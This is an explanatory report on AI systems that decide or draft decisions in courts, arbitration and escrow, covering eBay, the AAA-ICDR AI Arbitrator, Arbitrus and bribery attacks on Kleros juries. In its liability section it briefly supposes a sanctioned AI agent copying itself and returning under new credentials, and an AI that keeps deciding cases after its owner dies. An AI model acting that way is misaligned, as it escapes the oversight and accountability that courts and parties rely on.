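# Courts, Arbitrators and Escrow Agents Run by AI

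## What do judges, arbitrators and escrow agents do, and what changes when AI does it?

An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides a dispute or drafts a decision that is normally adopted. Such systems now operate in or around courts, private arbitration and escrow services. They are part of online dispute resolution (ODR), in which the parties handle a dispute wholly or mainly through software, with or without a human decision-maker. Every AI adjudicator has an operator, the company, institution or network that chooses, configures and runs it.

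A small dispute can illustrate what judges, arbitrators and escrow agents do. Suppose a client hires a freelancer to build a website for 500 dollars, then refuses to pay, saying that two of the pages do not work. The freelancer answers that both pages worked on delivery and that the client broke them afterwards. MediaPost reports that 2,184 of the 2,542 complaints freelancers filed with the New York City authorities between 2019 and 2023 concerned late or missing payment.

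### Four jobs

Settling the dispute involves four jobs. Someone holds the 500 dollars while the two sides argue. Someone establishes the facts, in this case whether the pages worked on the day of delivery. Someone decides whether the contract, given those facts, requires full payment, part payment or none. Finally, an enforcer carries out the decision by releasing the money or forcing the client to hand it over. The same person usually establishes the facts and makes the decision, but can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a judge can read the contract correctly and still believe the wrong party about the pages.

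A court is part of a state's judicial system. Its judge finds the facts and decides the case, and the client cannot avoid a decision by refusing to take part. But the court does not normally hold the money in advance, and it leaves much of the work of collecting it to the winner. California Courts' *How to collect a judgment* states, "The court doesn't collect it for you." A freelancer who wins a small claim there has to find out where the client banks or works and then obtain a writ of execution, a court order for the sheriff to enforce the judgment. Only the sheriff or a similar officer may deal with the bank or the employer, according to California Courts' *How to collect your money*. The freelancer has to pay for these steps but may be able to add some of the cost to the debt.

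Arbitration is private dispute resolution in which the parties agree in advance to accept the decision (the award) of a third party (the arbitrator) as binding. Arbitrators cannot enforce their awards themselves. Awards have legal force under national statutes, many of which follow the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a template for legislatures from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2008). Under the Model Law, an arbitrator may order a party to preserve assets so that something remains to pay the award. If the loser still does not pay, the winner has to apply to a state court, which must enforce the award unless one of a short list of objections applies.

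In escrow, the client hands the 500 dollars to a third party, the escrow agent, before the work begins, and the agent keeps it until an agreed event happens. California's definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *Financial Code section 17003*, includes internet companies that hold money for the sale of services. The state's financial regulator wrote in reply to a licensing inquiry that only a licensed corporation may run an escrow business there (California DFPI, 2023). The agent's work takes little judgement when both sides agree that the event has happened, but if they disagree, the agent needs someone to decide.

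On the freelance marketplace Upwork, separate companies act as escrow agent and arbitrator. Payment Escrow Inc. (formerly Upwork Escrow Inc., according to Upwork's *What to know about the Payment Escrow Inc name change*) holds the client's money. Under the rules in Upwork's *Respond to an Escrow Dispute*, the client has 14 days after the freelancer submits the work to approve payment or request changes, and a freelancer who gets nothing can file a dispute. Upwork's own staff first try to broker an agreement. If they fail, an outside company called Brief will arbitrate for a fee that the two sides usually split, and the money goes where the arbitrator directs. The freelancer doesn't need a sheriff to enforce the decision, because the money is already in escrow and Upwork suspends the account of anyone who does not comply.

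Some Upwork cases never reach an arbitrator. If only one side pays the arbitration fee, that side receives the escrowed money, and if neither pays, the client gets it back. The price of a ruling therefore matters a good deal in small cases. A freelancer who expects the client to fight, and who thinks she has an even chance of winning, has reason to pay at most $250 for a ruling on $500. Under the Model Law, by contrast, the arbitrator must not treat a respondent's failure to answer as an admission, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

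*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI arbitrator could be cheaper and faster than a human one, and could help when the parties struggle to find a person they both accept as impartial.

### Three degrees of automation

Most of the AI adjudicators now attracting attention use a large language model. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the official advice to judges in England and Wales, defines this as an AI model that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a sentence. Given the contract and the messages between client and freelancer, such a model can produce a summary, a draft award or a one-line instruction to pay. How automated the process is depends on what happens to that text next.

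At the lowest degree, AI assists a human who decides. Judges in England and Wales may use AI to summarise long documents, but the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary holds them personally responsible for whatever appears in their name and tells them to always read the underlying documents. Brazil's National Council of Justice likewise leaves responsibility for the final decision with the judge, and the Canadian Judicial Council tells judges never to delegate their decision-making authority to AI, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. Under Council of Europe guidelines, generative AI output never binds a court, and people must always have effective access to a human judge. In the website dispute, a judge working this way might let AI sort the messages by date but would still read them.

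At the next level, AI reads the file and drafts a decision with reasons, which a person approves, edits or rejects. The best-known example is the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR), which produces draft awards in construction disputes, according to the ABA Journal's *Legal Rebels Podcast*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first from a major arbitral institution.

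The human who signs a decision is the decision-maker in law, but it is harder to know how much that person contributed. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025), the United Nations special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically. She also relays a concern from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, that judges may come to explain why they departed from the system's recommendation instead of why the freelancer won. The system's draft would then be the default, and a busy judge would have a reason to leave it alone. The term AI adjudicator therefore includes systems whose drafts normally become decisions, whoever signs them.

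At the highest degree, AI makes the decision and software carries it out. The software is usually a smart contract, a program that holds assets and transfers them when its coded conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger of which many computers keep matching copies. Leibo and colleagues treat smart contracts as a form of arbitration by algorithm that existed before modern AI. A smart contract can check for itself whether a deadline has passed or a payment has arrived, but not whether a website "works" in the sense the client and freelancer had in mind. An escrow contract for that kind of job therefore names an evaluator, which is a person, program or AI that decides whether the freelancer did the work. If the evaluator is an AI, an automated escrow can pay out on its verdict before any human has looked at the site.

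Automatic execution also moves the money before a court considers the loser's objections. In an ordinary arbitration, a client who loses and thinks the award improper can wait until the freelancer asks a court to enforce it and object then, and the court considers the objections before it compels payment. In an automated escrow, the loser has to recover the money afterwards, which means finding the recipient and a court with power over that person. Slow court enforcement burdens winners, but it also gives some protection to losers whom the arbitrator has wronged. Escrow had already removed much of that protection before AI, since Upwork also pays out according to the arbitrator's decision. But a company holds the money there, and a judge can order the company not to release it.

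Opinions differ on how far up this scale a legal system should go. Satterthwaite argues that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge, which rules out the highest degree for courts. *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that arbitration practitioners at a 2026 symposium took a similar view of their own field, saying that AI may help a tribunal but should not make the ultimate decision. The case for requiring a human is weaker in private disputes than in public ones, because a defendant in court did not choose the judge, while the client and the freelancer could agree to almost any method, including a coin toss. Whether it is sensible for them to agree to a method depends on what protects them if it goes wrong.

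### The protections that parties rely on

People have never been able to observe a judge's thinking directly, so legal systems have built up protections around the decision-maker, each aimed at a different failure.

- Independence guards against a judge who answers to somebody with a stake in the result. International standards require judges to decide free of pressure or inducement from any quarter, and Satterthwaite adds the companion duty of impartiality: a judge must be free of personal bias and must also appear so to a reasonable observer.

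- Disclosure of conflicts guards against ties that the parties could not discover for themselves. Under the Model Law, a prospective arbitrator must reveal anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about his or her impartiality. The default procedure gives a party 15 days after learning of a problem to challenge the arbitrator and, if the tribunal rejects the challenge, 30 days to take it to a court.

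- A hearing guards against a decision made on one side's story. UNCITRAL's text entitles each party to a full opportunity to present its case and to see whatever the other side submits. It also gives either party an oral hearing on request, unless they have agreed to do without one.

- Reasons guard against arbitrary decisions, because a judge who has to write down why the freelancer lost must at least have a why, and the freelancer can look for the mistake in it. Arbitrators must give them too unless the parties waive the requirement.

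- Appeal guards against honest error, by letting a second judge look at the first one's work. Arbitration largely gives this up in exchange for speed. An arbitrator who misreads the contract has made a mistake that the Model Law does not list among the grounds for cancelling an award.

- Personal liability guards against carelessness and corruption by giving the decision-maker something to lose. Many countries shield judges from lawsuits over mistaken rulings, so for them the threat is mostly discipline or removal. Escrow agents face a more commercial version. In California they need a licence, an experienced manager and membership of the Escrow Agents' Fidelity Corporation, according to O*NET OnLine's *License*.

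- A state that can overrule guards against a private system that has gone wrong as a whole, including its enforcer. The main tool is annulment, a court's cancellation of an award, which lawyers also call setting aside or vacatur. A party normally has three months to apply. The grounds include an invalid agreement, a party's inability to present its case, a tribunal that the parties did not agree to, and conflict with public policy.

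Few disputes have all of these features. A freelancer with a 500-dollar claim may already have given up a hearing and an appeal in exchange for a quick ruling based on documents. It is therefore often fairer to compare an AI adjudicator with that limited procedure, or with no procedure at all, than with a full trial.

### What a party cannot check

Several of these protections work because the decision-maker is a person with a history. An arbitrator can list her clients, but a language model has no such list, and if the freelancer asks it whether it favours clients over freelancers, its answer is not reliable evidence. The people who built and configured the system could give a more useful answer, but they may have interests of their own. Satterthwaite reports the UN Secretary-General's concern that private companies can influence courts through the design and training of the tools judges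 use. In the website dispute, a marketplace that ran its own AI adjudicator would have a motive to please a client who posts a hundred jobs a year, because that client brings in more revenue than a freelancer who completes one.

The opacity of AI tools also makes errors hard to check. According to the same UN account, it can leave a person unaware of how a decision was made, and a judge who uses such a tool may be unable to explain the decision. The freelancer can read the reasons an AI adjudicator gives and compare them with the contract, but she cannot easily tell whether those reasons produced the verdict. She also cannot detect a pattern from one case. A human arbitrator who interprets website contracts oddly affects only the people who appear before him, whereas an operator can run a model that interprets them the same way in thousands of disputes at once.

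Liability is the hardest safeguard to apply when AI does this work. Leibo and colleagues write that judges owe their legitimacy to a framework in which law binds them, parties can appeal, and someone can hold them responsible for misconduct. A sanctioned AI agent might copy itself and return with new credentials. A court can pursue the AI's operator if one exists and has assets. But Leibo and colleagues also imagine an AI, trusted with a certain kind of dispute, that keeps deciding cases after its owner has died and while the world changes around it, which would leave a court with nobody to pursue.

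In theory, AI could do better than people in some of these ways. Leibo and colleagues point out that designers can make an AI decision-maker transparent and open to audit, and that it need not have the personal ties that corrupt officials, though they add that algorithmic bias makes this less true than many people expect. An auditor can also run the same case through an AI a thousand times, which is impossible with a human arbitrator. But the operator controls the access needed for such an audit, and an individual party seldom has it.

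The central problem of handing adjudication to AI is that a party who cannot check the adjudicator's loyalties, errors or incentives must rely on something outside it, such as a court that can order the money back, an operator with something to lose, or an independent examiner with access to the system. Small claims leave fewer options. If someone is owed 500 dollars and loses her case, a remedy that begins with hiring a lawyer is of little use to her. Her protection therefore has to be in place before the case begins, and someone else has to pay for it.

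## How much have online dispute systems, arbitration bodies and courts handed over to AI?

The online marketplace eBay had to decide who would pay to resolve small disputes long before anyone could give them to a language model. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, Colin Rule (2017) recalls that his team discussed filing fees but saw that few people would pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute, so eBay paid instead. Its internal analysis found that the system more than earned back its cost because users contacted customer service less and kept trading. Rule ran dispute resolution at eBay and later co-founded a company that sold similar software, so he is not a neutral source, though he is frank about what users disliked.

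### eBay and PayPal

eBay's dispute system grew out of a university pilot in 1999. Ethan Katsh, the professor who ran it, recalls in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)* that a link on eBay's website brought in about 200 disputes in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before. By the 2010s eBay handled over 60 million disputes a year, averaging about $100 each, although only about 1 percent of purchases caused a problem. Rule reckoned that even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have kept up, so his team wrote software to do most of the work and left exceptional cases to people.

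A complaint about a purchase could pass through three stages. The software first asked the buyer what had gone wrong, such as whether the item had never arrived or had arrived broken. A buyer worried after four days might learn that parcels from the seller's area usually took seven, and the complaint would end there. Next, the software helped the buyer and seller negotiate by message. If they could not agree, either could send the case to eBay and its payment company, PayPal, for a decision.

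According to Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2013), automated mechanisms satisfactorily resolved over 80% of disputes. These mechanisms included diagnosis and negotiation, so many of the disputes presumably ended because the two sides agreed, not because software judged them. When the two sides disagreed about an item, a customer support team decided who was right (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014, *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*).

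eBay did automate one kind of decision completely. When someone won an auction and never paid, the seller could report it, and the buyer could then pay, prove that he had already paid, or ask to cancel the sale. If the buyer did none of these, the seller could give him a "strike", and a buyer who collected too many strikes in a short time lost his account. No person looked at the case unless the buyer appealed. Even then, eBay granted every first appeal automatically, without telling buyers that it did so, and 98 percent of appeals were first appeals. Rule counts a few thousand manual reviews a year, while the 2014 article he co-wrote has tens of thousands. Since the process handled tens of millions of disputes, people saw roughly one in a thousand at most.

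eBay could afford to be this relaxed because so little was at stake. A seller whose auction fell through still had the goods and had lost only eBay's own fee, usually under 2% of the price, which eBay could refund. Nobody forced the buyer to pay. And a buyer who received a strike by mistake could get rid of it by asking.

Buyers' claims involved more money, and eBay's control over payments helped it enforce its decisions. If contacting the seller hadn't resolved the problem after three business days, the buyer could escalate the case, and eBay would say within 48 hours whether it qualified for a refund of the full price and original shipping. eBay owned PayPal at the time, so it often ran the account that had received the buyer's money and could recover the refund from it after ruling against the seller. The guarantee covered only purchases made through approved payment methods. Sellers who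 wanted to keep trading also had reason to accept the result, because eBay could limit or suspend their accounts.

eBay's remedy was narrow. Del Duca and colleagues imagine a phone whose faulty battery sets fire to the buyer's house and burns his family. He could recover the price of the phone through eBay but would have to go to court for everything else. eBay also set sellers' fees, chose which listings to promote and suspended accounts, and Rule concedes that users rarely saw it as impartial.

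The process for unpaid auctions reached the highest of the three degrees of automation, where a machine decides and software carries out the decision. But it ran on fixed rules written by programmers and needed no AI. Disputed claims about goods stayed at the lowest degree, where software helps people decide.

### Public tribunals and courts

Public bodies have adopted the early stages of this model more readily than the automatic verdict. Rule moved to Tyler Technologies, where he works with American state and local courts on online dispute resolution, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts*. The Canadian province of British Columbia opened a tribunal along these lines, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, in 2016. It handles about 8,800 disputes a year in six areas, including condominium disputes, car accidents and small claims under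 $5,000, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*. A freelancer there who was owed $500 for a website could use it.

A claimant at the Civil Resolution Tribunal would start with the Solution Explorer, an online guide that asks about the problem and offers relevant legal information. If she then filed a claim, it would go through screening, negotiation and facilitation, and a tribunal member would decide whatever remained in dispute. In one monthly report, the tribunal recorded 2,065 uses of the Solution Explorer for small claims and 635 new small claims. The gap suggests that many people either solve the problem or drop it before anyone has to judge it, but one person may use the guide several times, so the figures do not give a success rate.

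The Civil Resolution Tribunal's members are human, so it reaches the lowest degree of automation at most. Unlike eBay, it does not control the money in dispute, so a winner whose opponent does not pay has to enforce the order through the courts.

Courts have also kept judges in charge, although press coverage has sometimes suggested otherwise. In *Not a Robot Judge*, Giacalone (2026) thinks the larger change is in how legal systems operate around the people who work in them, and calls the popular picture of a machine replacing the judge misleading. American courts fit that description, as they already use AI for both administrative and judicial tasks, according to a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen of Stanford cited in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026).

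China has gone further than most countries in digitising its courts. Hangzhou opened the first internet court in 2017, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed in 2018. These courts hear disputes that arise online, such as those over purchases, loans and copyright, and the parties file papers and attend hearings online. In 2019, Agence France-Presse described an on-screen "virtual judge" in Hangzhou, but human judges watched the proceedings and made the important rulings. The "smart court" programme gives judges across the country software that finds similar cases, prepares documents and flags proposed judgments that depart from the usual pattern.

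In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts that AI must never replace a judge in deciding a case, and that its results are for reference only. Officially, this keeps Chinese courts at the lowest degree, but in practice some are moving towards the middle one. In 2024 Shenzhen's intermediate court introduced a system that uses a large language model to help draft judgments. The warnings about unusual judgments also put pressure on a judge to conform, even if she writes every word herself, because she is more likely to have to explain a departure from the usual result than agreement with it.

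The best-known example of an AI judge, Estonia's, never existed. In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that the Estonian Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims under 7,000 euros. People repeated the story for years in articles and talks about the future of law. In February 2022 the ministry published a correction calling the article misleading and saying that Estonia's public sector had no such project and no ambition to start one. The ministry was interested in automating procedural steps, but Estonia had not handed any part of deciding verdicts to AI.

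### The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator

Private arbitration has handed more over to AI than the courts have, because the parties can agree to a procedure that no state could impose on them. The most developed example is the AI Arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced its opening on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. One such dispute could be a subcontractor's claim that a builder owes her $20,000 for drywall.

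The subcontractor first needs the builder to agree to AI-led arbitration. An older contract that only names the American Arbitration Association's rules does not commit him to it, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set the terms. Both sides consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision in the case", which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The subcontractor pays $2,500 when she files and gets it back only if the builder refuses to take part. He has 10 business days to answer. If he refuses but is bound to arbitrate with the association anyway, the case moves to one of its ordinary procedures.

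The subcontractor then uploads her argument, evidence and legal authorities, the builder replies, and she may respond once more, with 10 business days for each round. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator considers anything else. If the builder agrees to the procedure and then stops responding, the case proceeds without him.

The AI then summarises each side's claims and exhibits, and each side can correct the summary of its own submissions. It uses this material to write a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and both sides can comment on that too. For example, a subcontractor who sees that the summary omits an invoice can point this out before anyone relies on it.

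The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any ties to the parties, and if a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI appoints another. This is more generous to the objecting party than the Model Law, under which a challenged arbitrator may stay. The rules have no procedure for challenging the AI.

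After the parties have commented, the arbitrator checks and edits the list of issues. The AI then analyses the issues, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis. Next, the AI drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and the division of costs. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. So the subcontractor can catch an invoice the AI left out, but not a wrong conclusion it drew from one it included.

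In the last step, a human arbitrator reviews the draft and may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it. The arbitrator normally has to issue the signed award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the parties can ask the arbitrator only to correct clerical or arithmetical errors. The winner may ask a court to enforce the award. Neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for mistakes.

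This is the middle degree of automation, in which AI drafts and a person approves. The association's website credits every decision to the human arbitrator, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "preliminary decision" in its own rules. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) fears that arbitrators will end up reviewing work they would once have done themselves. The association could partly address her concern by publishing how often its arbitrators change the outcome of a draft.

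The association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a digest of The Verge's article, notes that the system runs on OpenAI's models. A system trained on past awards learns how construction arbitrators reason, but also picks up any habits they share. If arbitrators have tended to read a certain payment clause in the builder's favour, the system's drafts may do the same. Gorer adds that arbitration awards are often confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to check for such a tendency.

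The association says the AI Arbitrator resolves cases 20–25% faster and 35–45% more cheaply than its traditional documents-only procedure. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the same institution projects 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be 40–50% faster. Both time savings depend on how quickly the parties work. If the builder and the subcontractor use all the time the rules allow, they will spend eight weeks on the response and submissions before the comment stage begins.

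These figures come from testing because there were no completed cases at the time. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. Companies filed almost 12,000 cases against each other with the American Arbitration Association in 2025, according to its *2025 AAA Annual Report*. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found lawyers enthusiastic about the idea but reluctant to go first. Once a dispute has begun, a builder who expects to lose has little reason to speed things up, so the system may not be used until disputes arise under new contracts that name it in advance.

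The association has nevertheless opened the system to commercial cases in general. In May 2026 it still handled only construction claims of up to $25,000, with disputes between insurers and healthcare providers planned next. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association expects to extend it to consumer and employment disputes eventually. Consent would mean less in those cases, because a company usually writes the contract and the customer or employee signs it without reading it.

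In March 2026 the association also announced the Resolution Simulator, which applies the same analysis to one party's documents and predicts a non-binding result. It can save people from pursuing hopeless claims. It might also favour parties that arbitrate often. A builder with many similar disputes could learn which arguments the system responds to, which would be less useful to a subcontractor with a single claim.

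Gorer objects that disputes could split into two tiers, with human deliberation for expensive ones and AI for cheap ones. The objection has some force, but for many small claims the alternative is no ruling at all, and a supervised AI draft is probably better than that. But the price still shuts out the smallest claims. A $2,500 fee is a tenth of a $25,000 claim and five times the $500 the freelancer is owed for her website.

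### Arbitrus.ai

The start-up Fortuna Arbitration aims to take humans out of the arbitration process entirely. Its founders, Harvard law student Kimo Gandall, computer scientist Kenny McLaren and lawyer Brian Potts, launched their platform, Arbitrus.ai, in February 2025. LawNext describes it as perhaps one of the most ambitious attempts so far to automate legal decisions.

In a law review article, *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, the founders accept that no government will automate its courts overnight, and expect automation to start in private disputes. The Federal Arbitration Act, under which American courts enforce arbitration agreements, gives them an opening because it lets the parties choose who will decide. If two companies both prefer software that is cheap and predictable, it is not obvious why a court should insist on a person. The founders promise a tenth of the usual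 cost and a decision within three days of the final hearing. They predict an "Arbitration State", in which automated private bodies settle a growing share of legal conflicts.

In Arbitrus, several statistical models vote on the basic outcome, a large language model then writes the legal reasoning, and another AI system checks the text. A human reviews the result, at least in the early period. Choosing the outcome before writing the reasoning is a weakness, because the reasoning may have little to do with how the models reached the outcome. The written reasoning could still expose a decision that nobody can justify, but it would be much less useful for finding out what decided a close case.

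The evidence of quality is also thin. The founders, who were selling the system, tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported that it invented nothing, addressed every issue and cited relevant case law with two exceptions. These checks are useful, but they don't establish whether the right side won.

Another objection, which Quinn Emanuel reports is widespread among practitioners, is that weighing evidence and witnesses' credibility takes a human kind of judgement. Potts has a partial answer, since Arbitrus accepts video of witnesses under cross-examination, but that doesn't show the system can tell who is lying.

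The argument from consent is strongest for companies that negotiate their contracts, but Arbitrus also offered to hear consumer cases, with fees as low as $225 on its first price list. Commercial claims under $75,000 cost $2,500 to open and another $2,500 to close, which is twice the filing fee for the AAA-ICDR system, which has a human arbitrator. The promised saving must therefore come mainly from larger disputes or lower legal bills.

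Arbitrus is at the middle degree of automation because a human reviews its output. Without that review, AI would make the decision, but Arbitrus would still fall short of the highest degree because no software would carry the decision out. Fortuna does not hold the disputed money, so a winner who was not paid would still have to go to court, where the loser could argue that a machine's ruling is not an award.

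## How does crowd arbitration such as Kleros reach a verdict, and when does it fail?

In Kleros, a crowd-arbitration network, people decide the case and a smart contract pays the winner, whereas Arbitrus automates the judging and leaves the winner to collect the money. Kleros jurors are strangers to the parties, and nobody interviews or licenses them. Each one puts up a deposit, and those who vote against the final result lose money to those who voted for it.

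### From deposit to verdict

*Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) illustrates the system with a dispute between a client in France and a programmer in Guatemala over a couple of hundred dollars for a website. The 500-dollar website dispute would go through Kleros in much the same way.

Before the work starts, the client pays the $500 into an escrow contract that names Kleros as arbitrator. The contract also sets the number of jurors, the specialist court they come from and the rulings they can choose, which might be to refund the client, pay the freelancer or give her another week. The parties have to agree on these options in advance because the software can only carry out rulings it has code for.

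Anyone can offer to serve as a juror by buying PNK, Kleros's own token, and staking it (locking it up as a deposit) in one of the courts. When a dispute arises, the software draws jurors at random, giving every staked token the same chance. Someone who stakes twice as many tokens is therefore twice as likely to get any given seat, and a large holder can get several seats on one panel. This favours the rich, but giving every account an equal chance would be worse, because an attacker could open a thousand accounts. Lesaege and colleagues also planned courts in which each verified human would have at most one vote.

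The client and the freelancer submit their evidence, and the jurors read it alongside the court's written policy, which works like a judge's instructions to a jury. In most such designs, votes are hidden at first. Each Kleros juror submits a hash, a digital fingerprint of the vote combined with a random number. Once voting closes, the jurors reveal their votes and numbers, and the software checks them against the fingerprints. This prevents jurors from copying one another's votes or changing their own after seeing the rest. Some low-stakes courts may let jurors vote openly instead.

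The ruling with the most votes wins the round. Jurors who voted for it recover their deposits and share the round's fees and the other jurors' forfeited deposits.

A party who dislikes the result can appeal to a panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31. As the panels grow, the case moves from the specialist court to broader ones and can end up in the General Court, to which every juror belongs. The contract then transfers the $500 according to the last ruling. That ruling also decides which jurors in all the earlier rounds get paid, so a juror in the first round has to think about how a later panel might rule.

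### Why a juror might vote honestly

Kleros cannot check that jurors have read the evidence, so it relies on a Schelling point, the answer people choose when each is rewarded for matching the others and they cannot communicate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they had no way to arrange it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth is a better place to meet only because other people are likely to think of it too. Kleros's founders hope that the truth will stand out to jurors in the same way.

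Suppose three jurors in the website case each risk a $20 deposit for a chance to earn a $10 fee, and nobody appeals. Each juror's gain or loss then depends on the other two as follows.

| How the other two jurors vote | Juror votes for the freelancer | Juror votes for the client |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the freelancer | +$10 | −$20 |
| One each way | +$25 | +$25 |
| Both for the client | −$20 | +$10 |

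In the middle row, the juror's own vote decides the case, and the two winners share $30 in fees and the third juror's $20 deposit.

The table doesn't account for who deserves to win. If all three jurors vote for the freelancer, none can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. But a unanimous vote for the client is also an equilibrium, even if the pages plainly worked on the day of delivery. The same is true of any rule that jurors expect each other to follow, such as siding with whoever filed the complaint. Jurors who care only about money will vote honestly if they expect the others to do so.

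Honest jurors also have to spend time on the case. Lesaege and colleagues work out when that is worth it. Let *f* be the fee, *D* the deposit, *e* the value of the juror's effort and *M* the number of jurors. A careful juror finds the winning answer with probability *p*, and a lazy one hits on it with probability *t*. If everyone else is careful, the average earnings are

- careful juror: (*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D* − *e*
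- lazy juror: (*f* + *D*)(*t*/*p*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D*

The court should set the fee and deposit so that careful jurors can expect to make money and jurors who vote at random can expect to lose it. In the website case, suppose that the effort is worth $5 and that careful jurors are right 90% of the time. They make about $5 a case, while a juror who tosses a coin loses about $3. But if the court sides with clients in 80% of its cases, a juror who always votes for the client without reading the case makes about $6.60, more than the careful juror. Raising the deposit to $100 makes the lazy juror lose about $2 a case, but an honest juror who reads a close case differently from the rest then loses $100.

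### What it takes to capture a panel

An attacker can simply try to get most of the seats. If he holds a share *a* of the tokens staked in a court, his chance of filling at least two seats out of three is 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³, or 3*a*² − 2*a*³. With 30% of the tokens, he succeeds about 22% of the time. The same calculation for larger panels gives these chances of a majority:

| Attacker's share of staked tokens | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 15 jurors | 31 jurors |
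|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% | 5% | 1% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 79% | 87% |

Each appeal reduces the attacker's chances if he holds less than half of the tokens and improves them if he holds more. Against an attacker with more than half, a victim who keeps appealing makes defeat more likely. These figures apply when every other juror votes against the attacker. In a close case, some honest jurors will vote for him by mistake, so he will need fewer tokens.

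An attacker's influence depends on their share of the tokens staked in the court that hears the case, and that court may be small. Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, conclude from earlier research that people who can afford large stakes often dominate Kleros's juror pools, and that niche courts with few jurors are the most exposed to coordinated voting. Moving appeals to a broader court helps because the attacker's tokens are a smaller fraction of the total there.

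However, the freelancer has to reach the larger panels. At $10 per juror, the first panel in the website case costs $30 and the next three cost $70, $150 and $310. The total is $560, more than the sum in dispute. Under some Kleros contracts both sides must put up money for an appeal, and a side that does not pay loses by default, much as on Upwork. Lesaege and colleagues recognise that a rich party could use this to exhaust a poor one, so they let outsiders pay the freelancer's share in return for part of the client's stake if she wins. That should work when she is obviously right. In a close case an outsider has less reason to fund her appeal, so the dispute may end in the first round, where the 22% chance applies.

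To be certain of winning, an attacker needs half of all the tokens. Lesaege and colleagues argue that buying so many would drive up the price, and that the tokens would lose most of their value once people knew the court was corrupt. As a last resort, honest users could "fork" Kleros by starting a copy in which the attacker's tokens count for little. In 2021 the software had no formal procedure for this, so users would have had to organise it themselves. A fork would punish the attacker but not reverse the ruling he had bought, so the freelancer would still be out $500.

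### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Buying votes can be cheaper than buying tokens. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe that the attacker has to pay only if the attack fails. Vitalik Buterin, who credits Andrew Miller with the attack, co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain on which Kleros runs, and had proposed an early token that paid people for voting with the majority.

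In Buterin's version, voters who match the majority earn a reward *P* and the others earn nothing. The attacker promises everyone who votes for the false answer *P* plus a small extra amount, ε, payable only if the true answer wins. A smart contract can make the promise credible. In the website case, the bribe must cover the lost deposit as well as the missed fee, so the client might offer each juror $31.

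| How the other two jurors vote | Juror votes for the freelancer | Juror votes for the client |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the freelancer | +$10 | +$11 |
| One each way | +$25 | +$25 |
| Both for the client | −$20 | +$10 |

A juror now never earns less by voting for the client than by voting for the freelancer, and usually earns more, whether or not the juror believes the bribe will work. If all three jurors therefore vote for the client, the client wins and owes them nothing.

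The bribe can fail in the middle row, where a single vote decides the verdict. A comment on *The P epsilon attack precommitment in cryptoeconomics* points out that Buterin's table leaves out this case. The deciding juror earns $25 either way, so the bribe gives him no reason to change his vote. A panel with two honest jurors and one bribed one is therefore stable, and the client loses and still has to pay $31.

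Jurors could exploit this by agreeing that only some of them will take the money. Lesaege and colleagues cite a version in which each juror accepts the bribe with a certain probability as one answer to the attack. But Buterin had already explained that such plans tend to fail because a juror who cannot be sure what the others will do is always at least as well off taking the bribe, so each has a reason to abandon the plan.

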